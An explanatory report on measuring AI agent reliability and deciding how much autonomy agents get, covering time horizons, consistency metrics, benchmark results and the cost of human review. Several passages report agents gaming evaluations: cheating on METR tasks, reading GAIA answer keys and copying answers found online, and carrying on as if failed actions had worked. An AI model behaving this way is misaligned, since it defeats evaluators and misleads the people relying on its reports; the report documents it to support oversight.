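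Agents complete far more tasks when they can correct their mistakes. An agent that gets one step in 100 wrong, but repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, has an effective error rate of 0.1 per cent and finishes 90 per cent of 100-step tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced METR's measure of task length, attributed the growth in what agents could complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Coding suits recovery because an agent can see from a failed test that something is wrong and try again. But if Robin refunds the wrong customer, noticing the error doesn't recover the money.

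METR's measure can also be used to test the whole calculation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon as the length at which it should succeed 80 per cent of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent runs. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 50 per cent horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

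| Model (2026 release) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

All four ratios are above 3.1, so success falls more slowly beyond the 80 per cent horizon than a constant error rate would predict. For Mythos Preview, a constant rate would put the 50 per cent horizon at about 9.6 hours instead of 17.4. The exact ratios deserve little weight, though, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for that 17.4 hours runs from 8.5 to 55.1, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. METR (2026) also cautions that both horizons come from a single two-parameter curve, so better results on very hard tasks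 can lower a model's 80 per cent figure.

A reanalysis with a more flexible curve also suggests that the risk of failure per minute is not constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily for longer ones. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

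Errors are not independent either. METR runs each task six times. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50 per cent horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, all six would agree on only about 3 per cent of tasks. Much of the risk of failure therefore depends on the particular task, which helps to explain the slow decline. If an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2 per cent of steps in the other half, its average error rate is 1 per cent, but it completes 57 per cent of 100-step tasks. It would complete 37 per cent if every task had the average error rate.

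Newer models manage longer tasks. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models still do worse than people on work that calls for judgement. Cheating makes long tasks harder to score. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counts it as success.

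Agents do less well in everyday work. OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models.

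*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the company figures to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. Its ratios imply 80 per cent horizons of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, against 26.7 hours from an extrapolation of METR's trend. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which was estimated from another index of model ability. Real assignments may also be vague or impossible, and if a fifth of them were impossible, even a perfect agent could not complete more than 80 per cent. Figures from a business's own kind of work are still the better guide to what it can delegate, because its staff also hand over vague requests.

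### Removing variation, and using it

A deployer can remove sampling randomness with greedy decoding or a fixed seed, and a server operator can remove numerical variation if it accepts the overhead. Ordinary code in the harness can sort retrieved notes by a fixed rule and convert every date to one format. A form with separate boxes for the order number and the fault would reduce the effect of wording but not remove it, because customers would still describe faults in their own words. Other companies will still change their websites, and the agent will still make some mistakes at individual steps. Repeatability also doesn't make an agent right, since a deterministic Robin that misjudges the kettle case will misjudge it every time it receives the same input.

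Greedy decoding can also hide a close decision. If "refund" scores barely above "replace", ten tests at temperature zero may all end in a refund, and the shop won't learn that a slightly different complaint could change the result. Ten tests at temperature 1 would probably produce both outcomes. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues more broadly for variability and against deterministic inference.

Variation is most useful when an agent can try several solutions and there is a way to pick out a good one. If each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 97 per cent of the time. The GPT-5 results suggest a lower ceiling, because if a third of tasks fail on every attempt, repetition can't raise the share solved above two-thirds.

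The method also needs a reliable check. A programmer can run tests on five versions of a program, but no such test exists for a disputed refund. The shop could ask Robin for five draft decisions and follow the majority, which would filter out occasional slips but not a mistake that most of the drafts share. The harness would have to hold back the payment until the drafts had been compared, because five separate refunds for the £40 kettle would total £200.

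## How reliable are agents, and is reliability improving?

Agents have become much more accurate since 2024, but their reliability has improved less, and unevenly. Most now cope well with failed connections, and the newest cope better with reworded tasks. But many still get different results when they repeat the same task, and few can tell which of their finished tasks went wrong. Much of the evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who released their study in February 2026 and revised it in June.

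Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for a language model agent, because its tasks are open-ended, its surroundings keep changing and it is unclear what counts as failure. For example, if the agent Robin refunds the right customer without checking her identity, the outcome is correct but Robin has broken a rule.

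They therefore measure four narrower properties that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Consistency here means behaving the same way across repeated runs. Robustness is the ability to keep working when the wording, data formats or tools change. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers only how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm follows. The study leaves out deliberate attacks.

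### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose the shop tests two agents, and each succeeds on 80 per cent of its runs. Like the agent that failed only on gift-card purchases, Agent A always passes the same eight tasks in ten and always fails the other two. Agent B has a 0.8 chance of passing any task on any run. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such agents by their outcome consistency:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*pₜ* − 1)²

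*T* is the number of tasks and *pₜ* is the share of runs on task *t* that succeed. The term 2*pₜ* − 1 equals 1 if every run succeeds, 0 if half succeed and −1 if every run fails. Squaring it gives a task whose runs all fail the same score as one whose runs all succeed. Agent A scores 1 on every task, and Agent B scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

Tests of agents commonly use two other measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. According to *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), pass@k comes from the evaluation of computer code and pass^k from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. If runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. The evaluator then averages over tasks.

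| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Success on all five runs (pass^5) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Success on at least one of five runs (pass@5) | 0.80 | over 0.99 |

Agent B suits a programmer who can test several attempts. The shop pays out on the first attempt, so it would prefer Agent A, whose failures are predictable.

In practice, an evaluator has to estimate *p* from a few runs. If an agent passes *c* of *n* runs, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. For example, if an agent passes four of five runs, there are ten possible pairs of runs, and both runs succeed in six of them, so its estimated pass^2 is 0.6.

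Outcome consistency is calculated from the observed runs, and with few runs it tends to exceed its long-run value. Its expected value over *K* runs is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, so Agent B would score about 0.49 on average in a five-run test. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs from differences between tasks and from uncertainty in the final estimate, and recommends reporting confidence intervals.

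The measure also depends partly on accuracy. An agent with average accuracy *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², so one that succeeds on 95 per cent of its runs scores at least 0.81. Very poor agents can also score well. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page reports an accuracy of 20.5 per cent and an outcome consistency of 0.76 for this small 2024 model. Its consistency is high because it fails most tasks every time. A deployer should therefore read outcome consistency together with accuracy or pass^k.

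### The twelve metrics

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that someone would have to edit to turn one run into another |
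| Consistency | Resources | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by its mean, averaged over these resources |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool definitions |
| Robustness | Rewording | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
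| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
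| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it breaks one |

Suppose Robin looks up the account, then the order, then pays the refund. On the next run, Robin looks up the order before the account. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the metric for the mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in three steps, so the metric for sequence is 0.33. If the average run costs 10p with a standard deviation of 5p, resource consistency for cost is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

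To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it got the task right. They sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σᵢ (*nᵢ*/*N*) × |*yᵢ* − *cᵢ*|

where group *i* contains *nᵢ* of the *N* answers, *yᵢ* is its actual success rate and *cᵢ* is its average confidence. Suppose Robin reports 90 per cent confidence on 60 requests and gets 45 right, and 70 per cent on another 40 and gets 28 right. The first group is 15 points overconfident and the second is exactly right, so calibration is 1 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.91.

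Those confidence figures would still do little to help a supervisor decide which refunds to check. Success rates in the two groups are 75 and 70 per cent, so a high figure hardly distinguishes a good decision from a bad one. Discrimination, counting ties as half, is 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A shop could use an agent whose confidence percentages were far off if the refunds it got wrong nearly always had the lowest confidence, because staff could check those first.

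Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, which reflects both properties, to score predictability overall. Robin would score 0.79. But an agent that gave its true average success rate of 73 per cent as its confidence on every task would score 0.80 without distinguishing any task from another. In general, such an agent with accuracy *a* scores 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), which rises as accuracy increases above one half.

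Overall reliability is the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. It is not included in the overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters. An agent that did the maximum harm on 1 per cent of tasks would still have a safety score of 0.99. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all the metrics separate and sets a minimum acceptable result for each before testing begins.

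### What the Princeton study tested

The revised study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative, talks to a simulated passenger and changes bookings. The agent passes a task if the airline's database ends in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

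Each agent attempted every task five times, with temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One rewording referred to the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower as the "capital city where eiffel tower is". The researchers also ran the tasks with the altered data formats and tool faults described earlier.

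Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes two problems that were corrected between the February and June versions. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so an agent that passed four times in five scored no better than one that alternated between success and failure. Agents could also find the correct answers during the GAIA tests. The answer key was in a folder they could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to copies of the answers online. The revised results come from a harness that blocks access to the answers by these means.

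### What has improved since 2024

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of model development brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Scores for particular models, published by Princeton University, show where the gains occurred. The scores for Google's models come from the *Provider* page. Those for OpenAI's models come from the *Benchmark* page for GAIA and two pages of τ-bench results, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

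| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Rewording | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
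| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.5 answered almost twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.58. Its overall reliability was 0.07 higher, almost entirely because of better robustness. Princeton University nevertheless describes GPT-5.5 as no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessors. Princeton may be comparing it with a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at greater length, which the study also tested.

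The Gemini Flash models improved more, and their outcome consistency rose by 0.11 on GAIA and 0.13 on τ-bench. Higher accuracy alone could explain part of this gain, because the lowest possible consistency score is close to zero at 46.7 per cent accuracy and 0.34 at 79.2 per cent.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.86 for consistency on τ-bench, against 0.79 for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that more capable models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents were generally more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order they took them. Their costs were less predictable on GAIA's harder questions, partly because Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on them.

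Most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed, but their tolerance of rewording varied widely. A reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid bookings. But on GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and move further from the answer at each step.

Calibration clearly improved across generations, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench for many recent models but stagnated or fell on GAIA, where Gemini Flash dropped from 0.77 to 0.57. Newer agents therefore estimate how often they are right more accurately, but they are not consistently better at identifying their mistakes. This weakness is only partly visible in the overall predictability scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench, but an agent that reported 79.5 per cent confidence after every task would have scored almost the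 same.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64 per cent of tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so in about 6 per cent. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. A limit such as Robin's £100 check would not catch this error, because the harness would approve a £60 refund for a £40 kettle.

### Are the gains really small?

The scale used affects how small the gains look. In *New Paper*, an essay about the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve fast. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability to be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9.

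The natural comparison is therefore the share of the remaining shortfall that each generation removes. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the shortfalls on τ-bench roughly halved, from 41 to 19 points for accuracy and from 0.28 to 0.14 for overall reliability. On GAIA, the accuracy shortfall fell by 61 per cent and the reliability shortfall by 38 per cent. The pattern is the same from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, with reliability lagging accuracy slightly on τ-bench and by more on GAIA. The evidence that reliability trails accuracy is therefore much stronger for open-ended work than for structured customer service.

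The small number of tasks also limits what these comparisons can show. With 26 tasks in τ-bench, a single task going from an almost even split to five identical results would raise outcome consistency by more than GPT-5.5's rise from 0.80 to 0.83. The narrow coverage of two benchmarks is the first limitation listed in the paper.

They also used a single harness for each benchmark and expect that other harnesses could give quite different reliability profiles. Accuracy can change with the harness. On CORE-Bench, another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the original harness, according to Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, although corrected grading errors accounted for some of the gain. The Princeton scores describe a model in one harness, so an organization that uses a different one would need to run its own tests.

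Temperature zero removes one source of variation, so the study may overestimate the consistency of agents that work best at a higher setting. The researchers ran older models at zero but left reasoning models at the provider's default, because users can't change the temperature on those models. This difference in settings could explain some of the apparent lack of progress in consistency.

The good results with technical faults deserve caution too. The researchers triggered a fault on 20 per cent of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30 per cent chance of recovery on the first retry, 50 on the second and 70 on the third. Only about one fault in ten would remain after the retries, or roughly 2 per cent of all calls. An agent that made 20 calls would have about a one in three chance of meeting at least one lasting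 fault.

The safety scores rely on another language model, GPT-4o, which read the record of each run, looked for broken rules and rated the severity of errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe scores of 6 to 8 as high severity, such as exposing personal data. The formula counts that range as medium, with half the maximum weight, so these violations appear milder than they do on GPT-4o's scale.

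Judges also vary between runs. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared evaluation systems three times, and all three runs agreed in 76.3 per cent of cases. Comparing systems is a different task from finding broken rules, so the figure can't be applied to the Princeton results, but it is a reason to have people check a sample of a judge's decisions. The consistency scores avoid this problem because both benchmarks check success against a known answer or database state.

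Finally, choosing metrics involves judgement. The paper's list was fixed before the experiments were run so that the results could not influence it. The paper also acknowledges that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas each time would be useless.

### Newer models and other tasks

The Princeton tracker has no results for models released after May 2026. Later studies cover newer models, but they use different tasks and measures, so their scores can't extend the Princeton trend. These studies do show whether accurate agents still fail unpredictably.

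*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark closest to Robin's work. Its 507 tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and support for staff at a bank and a consulting firm. In a typical retail task, a simulated customer asks to change or refund part of an order, and the agent has to find the right item, check that it qualifies and update only that record. Software then checks the databases for wrong, missing or extra changes. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

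Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 per cent of runs and passed 47.5 per cent of tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5 per cent on every task, it would have passed almost none of them all 20 times. It therefore resembles Agent A, with a large set of tasks that it nearly always gets right. Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded on 57.4 per cent of runs but passed only 17.6 per cent of tasks every time. It trails Opus 5 by about 9 points on the first measure and about 30 on the second. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B is closer to Agent B, as it solved 89.4 per cent of tasks at least once but only 10.9 per cent every time.

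Newer models did not always do better. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3 per cent of runs, compared with 65.4 per cent for the older GPT-5.4. Performance also depended heavily on the field. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6 per cent of retail runs but only 8.3 per cent of car insurance runs.

These results also qualify the Princeton finding on technical faults. Li and colleagues attribute an average of 80 per cent of failures across models to problems with tools. The agents did not recover from errors, unsuccessful lookups or unmet preconditions, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. Trying again may resolve a timeout, but it won't help if the order database returns no match because the customer gave the wrong order number. The agent then has to ask her for the right one.

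In coding tests, the most accurate model is not always the most consistent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4 per cent. Over five runs per task, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for Astra, but Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, against 9 for Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent model within a task, yet its average score for the whole benchmark was the steadiest from one round to the next, because its good and bad runs on individual tasks cancelled out. Anyone who repeated the benchmark and compared only the total scores would have found it very stable.

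*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found similar instability when it repeated tasks from existing benchmark records. An agent using a Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five. On a common set of 50 tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18 per cent for one agent to 46 per cent for another. This suggests that consistency depends on the agent as well as the task.

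Other failures are stable. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench*, where the correct decision was to divert a case, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts, and the errors recurred from run to run.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers of present agents cannot pursue accuracy alone and expect reliability to follow, because two imperfect agents can have the same accuracy and very different patterns of failure, as Agents A and B do. They accept that a perfect agent would be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time. But they expect researchers to keep moving to harder tasks as agents improve, which would keep measured accuracy well short of 100 per cent.

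That reply is less convincing for a business whose tasks don't get harder. The kettle refunds of 2028 will probably look much like those of 2026. If Robin handled 99.99 per cent of them correctly, the shop could ignore how the remaining errors were distributed. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues say that unpredictability stops mattering in high-stakes autonomous work once accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent. They doubt that language model agents are on course to reach that level.

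The test laboratory Signal65 recently reported that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 agent jobs (98.6 per cent), including all 160 that involved governed data. A job counted as complete only if the whole task was right. This is closer to full reliability than any result in the Princeton data. When the documents the model received did not contain an answer, it invented one 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 7.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

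Even a perfect score on 280 jobs would not establish 99.9 per cent accuracy. When an agent completes *n* independent jobs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is 1.1 per cent for 280 jobs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 jobs without a failure, and more if any failed.

Fable 5.1 also had the least consistent runs of any model in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, where the tasks are difficult engineering work in unfamiliar code. The leading models can still fail at everyday office work too. In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that agents using these models failed to complete about four in ten tasks on ShellBench, a set of 100 tasks with short requests and untidy collections of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. Models may already be capable enough that reliability is a minor concern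 for some well-defined jobs, but a deployer can find out whether its own job is one of them only by running it many times.

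## How much autonomy can an agent of a given reliability have?

In 2025, most organisations that ran agents let them take only a few steps before a person intervened. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 86 survey respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot, 60 answered a question about autonomy. Among those 60, 68 per cent reported agents that take ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes, and 47 per cent reported fewer than five.

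Reliability was the leading difficulty, although the survey measured it loosely. Eleven of 29 respondents ranked "core technical performance" first, a category that also includes speed and scalability. The interviews give more direct evidence. Teams deliberately gave up capability to keep control, and 16 of the 20 made their agents follow a sequence of tasks fixed in advance. Their caution was reasonable, because the best 2025 model tested in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) failed about 40 per cent of 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online retailer. The survey respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks, so the survey's results may not hold for deployers in general.

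Usage data from 2026 suggest that people are loosening these limits, at least in coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users turned off all approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval prompts with an automated check by default on several of its plans, according to *Auto mode is now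 the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Approved output and final output

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person must approve an agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is final. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

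Suppose Robin, the shop's refund agent, gets 10 decisions in 100 wrong. If a clerk reads every draft and catches nine of the ten mistakes, one wrong decision reaches a customer. Without review, all ten do. In general, the share of all decisions that are wrong and take effect is *q*(1 − *s*), where *q* is the agent's error rate and *s* is the share of its errors that review catches. Robin would need an error rate of 1 per cent to do as well without review.

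A draft is worth having as long as the clerk spends less time reading it, and occasionally redoing it, than deciding from scratch. A person who only watches the agent spends less time, but can stop only actions slow enough to interrupt.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a retailer's agent makes 10,000 refund decisions a month and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Each mistake costs the retailer $200, and having a reviewer check a decision costs $5. Assume for now that reviewers correct every wrong decision they check.

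| Policy | Checks | Errors left | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 500 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Check everything | 10,000 | 0 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Check the least confident 20%, when confidence is uninformative | 2,000 | 400 | $10,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 |
| Check the least confident 20%, when they contain 80% of errors | 2,000 | 100 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

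A $5 check that can save $200 is worth making if the decision has more than a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong. When confidence is uninformative, decisions are wrong 5 per cent of the time at every confidence level, so the retailer should check them all. When confidence is informative, the doubtful decisions are wrong 20 per cent of the time and the others 1.25 per cent, so the retailer saves money by checking only the doubtful ones.

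For the $30,000 result, an agent that reported only high or low confidence would need a discrimination (how well its confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones) of about 0.82. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits, such as deciding whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Their discrimination was lower, ranging from 0.56 to 0.71.

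Claude Sonnet 5 was among the better systems. The half of its answers with the lowest confidence contained about 70 per cent of its errors. If the retailer's agent sorted refunds by confidence equally well, checking only the less confident half would cost $55,000 in total, more than checking every refund. The agent would still be wrong on 3 per cent of the other half, often enough to justify checking those refunds too.

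Differences in discrimination can matter more than differences in accuracy. Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5 per cent of audits and GPT-5.4 on 72.8 per cent. To reach a target of 76 per cent for agent and reviewers together, Chatrath and colleagues had to send 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's cases and 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's to a person. They chose each system's confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the rest. GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least review, at 10.9 per cent, but it did not qualify because its result of 76.2 per cent was too close to the target to rule out chance.

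A deployer that checks only doubtful decisions also needs to sample the confident ones, or it won't notice if they get worse. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do this. They use a second model to score each output, send low-scoring outputs to experts, and have people check a random sample of the rest.

A deployer can stop checking once it has good evidence that the error rate is below the break-even point. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much evidence is needed, using 3/*n* as the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* results without a failure. The retailer would need 119 checked refunds in a row without an error. This test is strict, since an agent with a true error rate of 1.25 per cent would pass it only about 22 per cent of the time. Good agents would pass more often if the test used a larger sample and allowed a few errors.

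### When reviewers miss errors

The totals change considerably if reviewers catch only some of the mistakes they look at. Checking nothing still costs $100,000.

| Errors that reviewers catch | Check everything | Least confident 20%, uninformative | Least confident 20%, with 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| 80% | $70,000 | $94,000 | $46,000 |
| 60% | $90,000 | $98,000 | $62,000 |
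| 13.6% | $136,400 | $107,280 | $99,120 |

Checking everything costs more than it saves if reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors. If the doubtful fifth really contains 80 per cent of the errors, checking only that fifth is worthwhile as long as reviewers catch at least 12.5 per cent of the errors in it.

The 13.6 per cent in the last row comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company was making a case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. A dangerous command also differs from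 a wrong refund, so the figure is a reason for caution about routine approval, not an estimate for the retailer.

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. This may be because plans deserve rejection more often, or because people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a long series of small ones.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. Better displays may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's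 assumptions. Reviewers found errors faster and felt surer of their judgements, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

The quality of review also limits what the whole system can achieve. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90 per cent of the cases they received, so no system could exceed 90 per cent overall, however many cases it sent to a person. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI flags errors in US food-benefit payments for staff to correct. In it, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors when staff corrected 60 per cent of the real errors flagged, and 21 met it when staff corrected all of them.

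A better agent does not necessarily lead to better final decisions. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the agent's error rate spends less time checking as the agent improves, so the share of final decisions that are wrong stays the same until the agent is good enough to need no checks. Reviewers who overestimate the agent do worse. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking briefs that each contained nine figures. When told that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently.

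### Making failures smaller

Deployers can also give an agent more autonomy if they limit the harm its mistakes do. Testing alone can't limit that harm, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out.

The deployer starts by setting the agent's permissions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". The deployer writes down which tools the agent may use, which actions it must never take, when it must stop and which actions need a person's confirmation. Software that the agent cannot override then enforces those rules. Robin's refund tool could be built to accept only an order number, pay only the card that bought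 the item and never pay more than the purchase price. This would rule out a £60 refund for a £40 kettle, which the £100 limit would allow. One team interviewed for the survey let its agent investigate faults and write reports for engineers, but gave it no means of changing the live system.

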